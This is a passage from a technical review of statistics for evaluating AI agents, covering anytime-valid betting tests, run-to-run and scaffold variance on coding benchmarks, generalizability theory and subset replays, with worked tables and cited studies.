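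The test is slower if the true rate lies between the two rates it compares. At a true rate of 85.5%, where the evidence from successes and failures balances, it takes an average of about 80 runs. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* is therefore too pessimistic in suggesting that the test might never end in such cases. The number of runs has no fixed maximum, though, so a developer with a limited benchmark may run out of tasks before reaching a decision.

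### Betting against a hypothesis

A newer family of methods requires neither a schedule of looks nor a specific alternative. The evaluator treats the evaluation as a series of bets against a hypothesis, for example that an agent solves at most half of all tasks. They start with one unit of money and, before each task, bet part of it at even odds that the agent will succeed. If the hypothesis is true, these bets make no profit on average, so a large profit is evidence against it.

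*Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (2026) uses this rule to update the wealth *E* after result *t*:

*E<sub>t</sub>* = *E*<sub>*t*−1</sub>(1 + *λ<sub>t</sub>z<sub>t</sub>*)

In this example, *z<sub>t</sub>* is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and *λ<sub>t</sub>* is the share of the money at stake. An evaluator who always bets half multiplies the wealth by 1.5 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure:

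| Task | Result | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved | 1.50 |
| 2 | Solved | 2.25 |
| 3 | Failed | 1.13 |
| 4 | Solved | 1.69 |
| 5 | Solved | 2.53 |
| 6 | Solved | 3.80 |
| 7 | Solved | 5.70 |
| 8 | Solved | 8.54 |
| 9 | Solved | 12.81 |
| 10 | Failed | 6.41 |
| 11 | Solved | 9.61 |
| 12 | Solved | 14.42 |
| 13 | Solved | 21.62 |

At task 13 the wealth passes 20, and the evaluator can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the betting continues. This is because a fair game cannot raise the average wealth above its starting value of 1. If more than 5% of players reached 20 and stopped there, the average would be above 1.

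Statisticians call a wealth process with this property an e-process. Its guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning that it holds however often the evaluator looks at the results and whenever the evaluator stops. The evaluator can change the share of wealth at stake from task to task, as long as they choose it before seeing the task's result. Poor bets make the wealth grow more slowly but do not increase the false-alarm rate.

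The wealth in this example is the ratio in Wald's test for a solve rate of 75% against 50%, because the factors 1.5 and 0.5 equal 0.75/0.5 and 0.25/0.5. The same bets can also compare two agents, such as an old and a new version. The developer ignores tasks that both solve or both fail and bets on the new version for the rest. Solving 11 of 13 remaining tasks would show that the new version is better.

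To get an interval, the evaluator runs a separate betting game for every possible solve rate and keeps the rates for which the wealth has never reached 20. The result is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every sample size, not just one planned in advance.

*Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* extends the idea to finding the best few of many models. It opens an account for every possible set of winners. Only one set is correct, and a wrong answer requires rejecting that set, so the chance of error stays below 5% however many sets there are. A full ranking involves many separate decisions, so *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) must divide the permitted error among them.

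### Savings on language-model benchmarks

Three papers from the summer of 2026 measure how much such rules save when evaluating language models. They use questions and writing prompts instead of long agent tasks, which affects how much of that saving an agent developer can expect.

*CELEUS* (June 2026) uses e-processes to estimate a model's error rate on a large pool of questions, and stops when the 95% interval is 5 points wide. The estimate uses both the results so far and a smaller model's predictions for the remaining questions. The table compares the median number of questions needed by *CELEUS* and by a standard betting method.

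| Questions | Pool | Standard betting | CELEUS without predictions | CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method used 54–62% fewer questions than standard betting. In a separate synthetic test, its 95% intervals missed the true value 2.1% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Cer-Eval, an earlier method that regroups the questions as results arrive.

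Agent developers would save less, because the full version of CELEUS reduces the number of correct answers that someone has to supply, but the model being tested still answers every question in the pool. Only the version without predictions would reduce the number of agent runs. The saving is also measured against another anytime-valid method. An ordinary interval 5 points wide needs at most 1,537 random questions if the evaluator fixes that number in advance.

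CELEUS also gives wide intervals on small benchmarks. To cover all similar questions and not just those in the pool, it widens the interval by an amount that depends on the pool's size. This adds 0.6 points on each side for SST-2 but would add 6.6 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. The interval would then be at least 13 points wide even after the agent had attempted every task.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, July 2026) tested confidence sequences on a more realistic pool of 500 questions, with simulated answers. Hsu and Shekhar used earlier models' results to predict which questions would be most informative, but choosing questions at random was competitive and sometimes better. A selection rule that rarely picks certain questions has to give them a large weight when it does pick them, which forces the evaluator to make smaller bets. Coverage was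 consistent with the intended 95%, but they ran few repetitions and checked only a grid of possible scores, a shortcut that they warn does not in general preserve the guarantee.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), an August paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports the largest savings. Pilditch's software, optstop, uses Bayesian statistics and stops an evaluation when a 97% credible interval is less than 5 points wide, or when further results barely narrow it. In nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten planned attempts per item, it would have skipped 57–97% of the attempts. The resulting scores differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 points on average.

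For tasks marked right or wrong, almost all of this saving came from running fewer repeats. In those three settings, the rule stopped testing after 318 to 815 attempts, and by then the model had tried every question at least once. An evaluator who planned only one run per task would have saved nothing. A looser target allows earlier stopping. With a permitted width of 20 points, optstop ended two 100-question tests after 24 and 63 attempts.

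Pilditch also measured coverage in simulations with a known success rate and a fixed number of tasks. Intervals that should have contained the rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. He attributes this to small samples and the difficulty of estimating a population average. A more specific explanation that fits the numbers is that optstop calculates its interval for the average over the tasks tested, which leaves out the between-task variance. That variance was half of the total in his simulations, and an interval that ignored it would contain the rate 82% of the time. The intervals therefore seem suitable for a fixed set of tasks but too narrow for the wider population.

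### Whether a Bayesian may ignore the stopping rule

Pilditch justifies his approach with the Stopping Rule Principle, which holds that the reason for stopping should not change a Bayesian conclusion. That conclusion depends only on the results and the prior (the assumption about plausible solve rates before any results). By contrast, an ordinary p-value depends on what else the researcher might have done, and *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) describes stopping at will when using p-values as cheating.

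Bayesians and frequentists mean different things by "valid". For a Bayesian, a 95% interval is valid if it correctly combines the prior with the results. If agents' true solve rates follow the prior, 95% of such intervals contain the true rate, regardless of the stopping rule. A frequentist wants the error rate to hold for each possible true rate separately, including the least favourable one.

If an agent solves exactly half of all tasks and a developer keeps testing until a 95% Bayesian interval excludes 50%, the developer will eventually reach that wrong conclusion, given unlimited tasks. A Bayesian can reply to this frequentist objection that a uniform prior gives a rate of exactly 50% zero probability, so this case does not affect the average over that prior. Both points are correct, but the frequentist objection matters in practice for agent development because many changes to an agent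 have no effect, and a prior that gives "no difference" zero probability describes them badly.

A Bayesian can avoid the problem by giving "no difference" its own prior probability and calculating a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the results than another. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves that a researcher who rejects a hypothesis when the Bayes factor against it reaches 20 has at most a 5% false-alarm rate, whenever the test stops. In this case the Bayes factor is an e-process, so Bayesians and frequentists can both accept it. If the hypothesis covers a range of rates instead of one, the guarantee may hold only on average over the prior for that range. *Safe Testing* (2019) constructs e-values whose guarantee holds for every rate in the range. A bad guess about the alternative then makes the test slower to detect a real difference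 but does not cause more false alarms.

*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) argues that these meanings often get confused. Some well-known arguments that Bayesians can stop whenever they like show instead that certain Bayesian methods control the frequentist error rate. That result does not extend to every credible interval, so a developer who needs a guaranteed false-alarm rate should check which kind of proof a tool relies on.

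### Task order, changing agents and parallel runs

All these methods can fail if the tasks are not run in random order. Suppose a benchmark lists its easiest tasks first, and an agent that solves 40% of the benchmark solves the first eight. The evaluator in the betting example would have a wealth of 25.6 and would wrongly conclude that the agent solves more than half. Shuffling the tasks before the first run prevents this. Pilditch notes that Inspect, the evaluation software that optstop works with, has a shuffling option that is off by default.

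The agent must also stay the same. If a developer edits the prompt after 30 tasks, or a provider updates the model, the results before and after describe different agents. The new version needs a new account that starts at 1.

With anytime-valid methods, the evaluator has to choose the hypothesis, the error rate and the betting method beforehand, but not the number of looks. If the evaluator abandons every losing account and reports only the one that reached 20, the error rate can exceed 5%.

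Running tasks in parallel creates two problems. Easy tasks tend to finish first, as Wang and colleagues saw with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, so processing results in order of completion undoes the shuffling. The evaluator can instead process results in the original random order or wait for the whole batch. The second problem is that results within a batch may depend on each other, for example because the agent keeps notes from one task to the next, and multiplying their separate factors may then be wrong. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how models read financial charts, places one bet on the average result of each independent block. The same method would work for independent batches of agent tasks.

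Some runs will also be in progress when the stopping rule is met. In one of Pilditch's tests, the rule would have stopped after 247 attempts, but a live run ended at 259. Pocock discusses a similar delay in drug trials, where late results can change the final comparison. With an e-process, a rejection remains valid even if late results reduce the wealth, because the error guarantee holds at every moment. The evaluator should still report the late results, since they improve the estimate of the score.

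### The price of being able to stop

An interval that remains valid however often the results are checked has to be wider than one that is valid for only a single check. With 200 tasks and a solve rate of 50%, the ordinary margin is 6.9 points. A common type of confidence sequence, tuned to be as narrow as possible at 200 tasks, has a margin of 10.7 points. It would need about 2.4 times as many tasks to match the ordinary margin.

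Tests that allow early stopping similarly need stronger evidence than tests with a fixed number of tasks. In the betting example, 10 successes in 13 tasks would be significant in an ordinary one-sided test planned for exactly 13 tasks, but they leave the bettor with a wealth of only 7.2.

How much a developer saves depends on the difference between the agents. Let *w* be the new version's share of wins among the tasks on which the two versions disagree. With the best possible bets, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

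*w* ln(2*w*) + (1 − *w*) ln(2(1 − *w*))

per disagreement, and it has to reach ln 20, or about 3. The table gives the approximate number of tasks this takes when the disagreement rate is 20%. The last column is for an ordinary one-sided test with 80% power, planned for exactly that lead.

| True lead | *w* | Betting, average tasks | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 75% | 115 | 117 |
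| 5 points | 62.5% | 474 | 488 |
| 3 points | 57.5% | 1,327 | 1,368 |

Betting helps when the lead turns out to be larger than the developer expected, but it saves almost no tasks if the developer already knows how large the lead is. A developer who plans for a 5-point lead would commit to 488 tasks with the ordinary test. If the true lead is 10 points, bets designed for a 5-point lead reach a wealth of 20 after about 157 tasks on average.

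For agents only 3 points apart, the average is more than twice the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the new version is no better than the old one, the wealth will never reach 20 in at least 95% of comparisons, and those comparisons will use every available task. A developer can avoid some of those runs by stopping early when the wealth falls very low or a useful lead has become unlikely. Stopping for these reasons cannot cause a false alarm, but it can discard real improvements. In the A/B simulations, stopping early for poor results without adjusting the design lowered the false-alarm rate below 5% and the power well below the intended 80%.

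## Measured variation across runs, tasks and scaffolds

The formulas for sampling error apply to any agent, but their inputs must come from experiments. Evaluators have to measure how often an agent's result on the same task changes from run to run, and how much its rank depends on the choice of tasks and scaffold.

### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, ran the largest experiment on repeated runs, reported in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with further training in agentic coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. They tested each model in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and its developers'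 suggested value. Each of the 12 combinations was run ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation across the ten runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
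| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. That gap tends to widen as runs are added, so the standard deviation, typically 1.5 points, is a better measure. With that standard deviation, two runs of the same agent differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time and by at least 3 points about a sixth of the time. Many papers report improvements of that size from one run of each agent.

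Because the tasks stayed the same, these figures measure only the within-task part of the variance. For an agent that solves 35% of tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks means about half of the total variance comes from chance within tasks and the rest from differences between tasks.

The variation comes from tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. Given five attempts per task, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym would solve 15.5% of the tasks every time, 47.1% never, and the other 37.4% only sometimes. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, whose scores varied less, only 27.1% would be solved sometimes but not always.

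### Temperature 0 and early divergence

A model can produce different outputs from the same input even at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most likely next token. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which can change with the hardware and with the other requests a server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

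Setting the temperature to 0 did not lower the standard deviation for any of the six model-scaffold pairs, and the estimate rose for four of them. Ten runs give a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 increases variation. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. A developer who uses it to get a steadier score may therefore measure a weaker agent than the one users will have.

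Bjarnason and colleagues compared identically configured runs token by token to find where they diverged. The first difference typically came within the first 1% of an attempt's record. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 with the suggested temperature and at token 56 with temperature 0.

In one example, a Django task asked for a new method in the Paginator class. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had the same first 93 tokens. Then the first continued with a plan to search for the class, and the second with a plan to check the Django source code. The first attempt searched a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. The model generates each step from text that includes its earlier choices, so a small difference in wording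 can lead to a different solution.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more for this reason, but they did not test this. Their results suggest that the timing of the first difference between runs matters little, since temperature 0 delayed it without making the scores steadier.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents truly differ by Δ points on a benchmark, and each has a run-to-run standard deviation of σ. If a developer runs each agent *n* times, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). For the usual 80% power, Δ must again be 2.80 standard errors, which gives

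*n* = 15.7 × σ²/Δ²

Bjarnason and colleagues apply this formula to the lowest, middle and highest standard deviations they observed. The table gives the number of runs of each agent on all 500 tasks.

| True difference | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single run is enough only if the developer already knows σ, because a developer can't estimate it from one run. One run of a frontier model on SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935 in June 2026. At that price, nine runs of each of two agents would cost about $13,000 to $17,000, and 36 runs of each would cost about $51,000 to $67,000. The result would still apply only to the benchmark's 500 tasks.

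Each task counts for more of the score in a smaller set. If a random subset has the same mix of steady and unsteady tasks as the full benchmark, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the factor by which the set shrinks, so 1.5 points on 500 tasks becomes 4.7 points on 50.

| Tasks | Standard deviation of one run | Standard deviation of the difference between two runs | Runs per agent to detect 5 points |
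|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6 | 15.0 | 71 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 15 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 500 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2 |

Every row of this table requires about 700 attempts per agent, before rounding up to whole runs. So when chance within tasks hides a difference between agents, using a small subset doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed, and the result covers fewer tasks.

### Later measurements

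The models in the 60,000-attempt experiment are well behind today's best, so its figures need checking on other models. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents three times each on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. One agent was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other three each used a different model with the Mini-SWE-Agent scaffold.

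The agents' standard deviations ranged from 0.9 to 3.3 points on the 200 tasks and from 2.1 to 4.0 on the 100. Hu and colleagues calculate that a standard deviation from three runs has a relative standard error of about 52%, so these figures are too imprecise to identify which agent varies least. Pooling the four agents gives a better estimate of 2.4 points on 200 tasks and 3.2 on 100. Scaling from a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks predicts 2.4 on 200 and 3.4 on 100.

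Other agents' scores have varied less between runs. *Chronos*, a system that helps coding agents use a project's history, scored between 79.6% and 80.6% in five runs on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, according to *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026). The standard deviation was 0.37 points, and even with so few runs, the true value is probably below 1.1. In *SWE-Doctor* (2026), three agents ran five times on 50 SWE-bench Pro tasks, with standard deviations of 2.0 to 3.4 points, below the 4.7 that scaling predicts.

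Much of this range is explained by how many tasks an agent solves on some runs but not others. A small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on 35. Its run-to-run variance was about a third of what the binomial formula would give if all attempts were independent and had the same success rate. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), the far more capable GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each, and 48 of them received the same score every time. *AgentLens* (2026) deliberately used a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, which had mixed results in 16 of 32 test scenarios.

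A developer can estimate this variation by running one agent twice on the same tasks. If a share *f* of the *n* tasks changes result, the standard deviation of a single run's score is about

√(*f*/2*n*)

*WatchPoint* (2026) tested web-development agents at temperature 0 and found that between 11.5% and 12.7% of tasks changed result when the same model repeated them. If 12% of tasks change result, the formula gives a standard deviation of 3.5 points on 50 tasks. Scores on individual groups of tasks can change much more. In one project of about 20 tasks, the score fell from 60% to 25% between two runs.

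The estimate should come from the subset that the developer will use. Medium-difficulty tasks are useful for separating agents, but a subset of them probably contains more tasks with uncertain outcomes than a random subset does.

Repeating a single task many times shows how little a few attempts can establish. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked six agents, built from three scaffolds with two models each, to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Each agent attempted the task 52 times under the same settings. They scored each result by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one.

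The best and worst of the six averages differed by 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between attempts by the same agent. Comparisons based on three attempts per agent put the weaker agent ahead 28–44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that distinguishing the scaffolds they compared would take 39 to 113 attempts with each. The exact numbers apply only to this task, but a developer who tunes an agent for one job faces the same problem.

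### The same model in different scaffolds

Changing the scaffold can change a score much more than repeating a run. At its suggested temperature, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% in nano-agent and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 therefore looks twice as good as DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, but almost the same in R2E-Gym. Ten runs of each make both comparisons precise, but neither shows which model is better in general.

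Changing the scaffold can also shift scores substantially without changing the order of the models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites HAL results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the SWE-agent scaffold and 34% in HAL's generalist scaffold. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower in the generalist scaffold, so Claude's lead was 22 points in each. However, both models would pass a 40% gate in SWE-agent, and neither would pass it in the generalist scaffold.

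With few tasks, an apparent scaffold effect may be due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o's score differed by up to 0.267 between scaffolds, or four of the 15 tasks, and the ranking of the models depended on the scaffold. Even if the better scaffold solved four tasks that the other failed, and the reverse never happened, McNemar's test shows that two equally good scaffolds would produce a split that uneven 12.5% of the time.

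### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of educational and psychological testing, can measure these effects together. It treats each condition that could have been different, such as the tasks or the scaffold, as a facet. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to ratings by language models, describes two steps. A G-study estimates how much each facet and combination of facets contributes to the variance in results. A D-study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable another design would be, such as one with more tasks.

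Hardy and colleagues applied the theory to 30,859 attempts from HAL's nine benchmarks and 13 in the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult tasks from many agent benchmarks. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, with *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, their reliability formula is

reliability = *σ*²<sub>M</sub> / (*σ*²<sub>M</sub> + *σ*²<sub>MT</sub>/*t* + *σ*²<sub>MS</sub>/*s* + *σ*²<sub>E</sub>/(*ts*))

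The terms have these meanings:

- *σ*²<sub>M</sub> is the variance between models once their results have been averaged over all tasks and scaffolds of the kind in the data. This is the difference that the ranking should capture.
- *σ*²<sub>MT</sub> measures how much better some models do on particular tasks than their general ability would suggest. More tasks average it out.
- *σ*²<sub>MS</sub> measures how much better some models do in particular scaffolds. Devstral-2's success in nano-agent is an example. Only more scaffolds average it out.
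- *σ*²<sub>E</sub> is everything left over, including chance in each attempt. More tasks and more scaffolds both reduce it.

The formula leaves out effects that are the same for every model, such as overall task difficulty, because they do not change the ranking. When an evaluator ranks complete systems, scaffold differences and the fit between model and scaffold become part of the signal, because the evaluator wants to compare them too.

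Hardy and colleagues calculate these variances in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of percentages. Log-odds suit solved-or-failed results better because percentage scores near 0% or 100% have little room to vary.

Reliability is the squared correlation between the measured values and the values that unlimited testing would give, so it runs from 0 to 1. If abilities and errors are normally distributed, a ranking with a reliability of 0.15 has 63% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The share rises to 73% at a reliability of 0.44, 83% at 0.75 and about 94% at 0.97.

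### Reliable rankings of systems, unreliable rankings of models

The table gives the reliability of rankings on each HAL benchmark, with the number of tasks HAL uses.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
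| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified (50-task version) | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Every benchmark ranks systems reliably, even AssistantBench, which has 33 tasks. Rankings of the underlying models are much less reliable, and the number of tasks does little to explain why. Model rankings are least reliable on Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks, and most reliable on CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45.

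With unlimited tasks, the formula reduces to *σ*²<sub>M</sub>/(*σ*²<sub>M</sub> + *σ*²<sub>MS</sub>/*s*), so the fit between models and scaffolds still limits its value. The largest possible gain from adding tasks is 0.097, on TAU-bench Airline. On the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the possible gain is less than 0.01.

Reliability depends on how much the compared systems differ, so the high figures for systems are consistent with the earlier calculation that a 5-point improvement can take about 620 tasks to detect. HAL's leaderboard contains weak and strong systems, which 50 tasks can separate easily. Two versions of one agent may be only a few points apart, in which case the same 50 tasks will often rank them in the wrong order. Hardy and colleagues likewise warn that reliability falls when the compared models are close in ability.

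Hardy and colleagues also measured how closely two scaffolds agree in ranking models on the same tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, this inter-scaffold reliability was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on Online Mind2Web. Changing the scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves while leaving its overall score about the same. In the pooled data, they estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model.

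Absolute scores are less reliable than rankings because the reliability formula for absolute scores also counts differences in task difficulty and the general effect of each scaffold as error. On several HAL benchmarks, the reliability of absolute scores stayed near zero even as tasks were added, which is another drawback of gates with a fixed threshold.

### Spreading a budget over benchmarks

When an evaluator wants to rank models on agentic work in general, the choice of benchmark is another source of variation, because some models do especially well on particular benchmarks. If all the tasks come from one benchmark, that advantage affects the ranking. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 for a single benchmark and 0.75 for HAL's nine, with the same total number of tasks.

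In a rough calculation from their estimates, using nine benchmarks instead of one raises reliability from 0.47 to 0.76, assuming one scaffold and unlimited tasks. The variance between models is about 0.61. The fit between model and benchmark adds 0.27, the fit between model and scaffold 0.13, and the combination of all three 0.30. Reliability with one benchmark is therefore 0.61/(0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30). Using nine benchmarks divides the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine.

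Hardy and colleagues set an illustrative target of a signal variance 2.5 times the error variance, which is a reliability of 0.71. About 14 tasks per benchmark, or 126 in all for each system, would reach this target, and random subsets of about that size also largely reproduced the full ranking. Reaching the target this way would cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set of HAL evaluations at the leaderboard's prices.

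The same estimates suggest that splitting those 126 attempts per model across two scaffolds would be even better. Two scaffolds with seven tasks per benchmark give a reliability of about 0.80, compared with about 0.73 for one scaffold with 14 tasks, though this doesn't count the work of setting up the second scaffold. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the data give a very imprecise estimate of how strongly models depend on scaffolds. At the lower end of the 95% interval for that effect, with the other estimates unchanged, reliability is 0.86 with one scaffold and 0.88 with two. At the upper end, it is 0.57 with one and 0.69 with two.

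Hardy and colleagues also compared their pooled model ranking with four outside benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The pooled ranking averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by plain average score. It did better on all four benchmarks, but each shared only 6 to 20 models with HAL, and the interval for the improvement included zero each time.

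### How far the estimates can be trusted

HAL has only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, and 11 of its 13 scaffolds appear on just one benchmark, so its estimates of scaffold effects are very uncertain. The 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability on Online Mind2Web is 0.004 to 0.577, which means the scaffolds might disagree almost completely or agree moderately well. Other small studies have the same problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), with five models, estimated the reliability of a set of safety evaluations at 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879.

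The pooled result also depends heavily on one benchmark. When Hardy and colleagues removed CORE-Bench Hard, the projected signal no longer reached even twice the error, the level that corresponds to a reliability of 0.67. A cheap nine-benchmark test might not reach the $8,144 target unless it included a benchmark that separates models as well as CORE-Bench Hard does.

Few agents in the data attempted the same task twice, so the leftover term combines chance variation between attempts with differences in how a particular model and scaffold handle a particular task. Separating the two would require a design like the one in *MedicalHarness* (2026), which runs every model in every scaffold several times.

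Scaffolds play a smaller role in other data. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed 166 evaluations of coding agents. Across all of them, models accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 38%, and the pairing of the two for 9%. But most of the models had run in only one scaffold, so their effects were hard to separate from those of the scaffolds. Among agents whose models and scaffolds each appeared in at least two combinations, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%.

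*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) avoids missing combinations by running three models in each of three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in results, models 2.7% and scaffolds 0.3%. In HAL's pooled data, models and scaffolds explained similar shares, about 3% and 4%.

The choice of scaffolds probably explains much of this disagreement. HAL usually compares a generalist scaffold with one built for the benchmark, while *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compares three that all suit coding. Even among those three, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

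## Replays of past results: do small subsets keep scores and rankings?

When a leaderboard publishes every agent's result on every task, researchers can test a small subset without running any agents. They hide most of the results, estimate the scores and the ranking from the rest, and compare the estimates with the full results.

### How a replay works

A replay starts from a table with one row per agent and one column per task. Each cell records whether the agent solved the task, or how often it succeeded if it made several attempts. The researcher holds out some agents, chooses a subset of tasks using only the other agents' results, and then scores the held-out agents on that subset.

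The separation matters because a subset can fit the quirks of the agents the researcher used to choose it. In an extreme case from *cua-speedrun*, a project that tests computer-use agents, a coding agent searched for ways to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from only 32 of them. It had results from six models, and after each attempt it learned how well its method predicted each model from the other five. Over 34 attempts, the prediction error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. For a seventh model, whose results the coding agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 points to 4.00.

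Replays usually measure agreement between two rankings with Spearman's *ρ* or Kendall's *τ*. Both are 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose five agents have these scores on a full benchmark and on two subsets:

| Agent | Full benchmark | Subset 1 | Subset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% (1st) | 60% (2nd) | 50% (3rd) |
| B | 58% (2nd) | 65% (1st) | 65% (1st) |
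| C | 45% (3rd) | 50% (3rd) | 55% (2nd) |
| D | 33% (4th) | 30% (5th) | 35% (4th) |
| E | 30% (5th) | 35% (4th) | 30% (5th) |

Spearman's *ρ* depends on how many places each agent moves. If *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks and there are *n* agents without ties,

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

In subset 1, four agents each move one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and *ρ* is 0.80. In subset 2, A drops two places and B and C each rise one, so Σ*d*² is 6 and *ρ* is 0.70.

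Kendall's *τ* is the number of agent pairs in the right order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. Five agents form 10 pairs, and each subset reverses two of them, so *τ* is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60 for both subsets. Without ties, (*τ* + 1)/2 is the share of pairs in the right order, here 80%.

Predicting scores is a stricter test. Researchers often measure the accuracy of predictions with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score, and negative for worse ones. The scores on subset 1 have an *R*² of 0.86. If its tasks were easy enough to raise every score by 20 points, *ρ* and *τ* would not change, but *R*² would fall to −2.14. Researchers usually correct for a subset's difficulty by fitting a regression to earlier agents, and *R*² then measures how well the correction works for new ones.

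### Item response theory

The first methods for choosing subsets came from question-and-answer benchmarks, which contain a lot of repetition. According to Ling and colleagues, less than 20% of the questions on some widely used benchmarks can give results close to those of the full set. Anchor Points (2024) groups questions that the same models tend to get right, runs one question from each group, and weights its result by the size of the group. tinyBenchmarks (2024) adds a statistical model of each question's difficulty. Flash-HELM (2024), the staged ranking procedure, draws its questions at random. For coding agents, HAL uses SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified.

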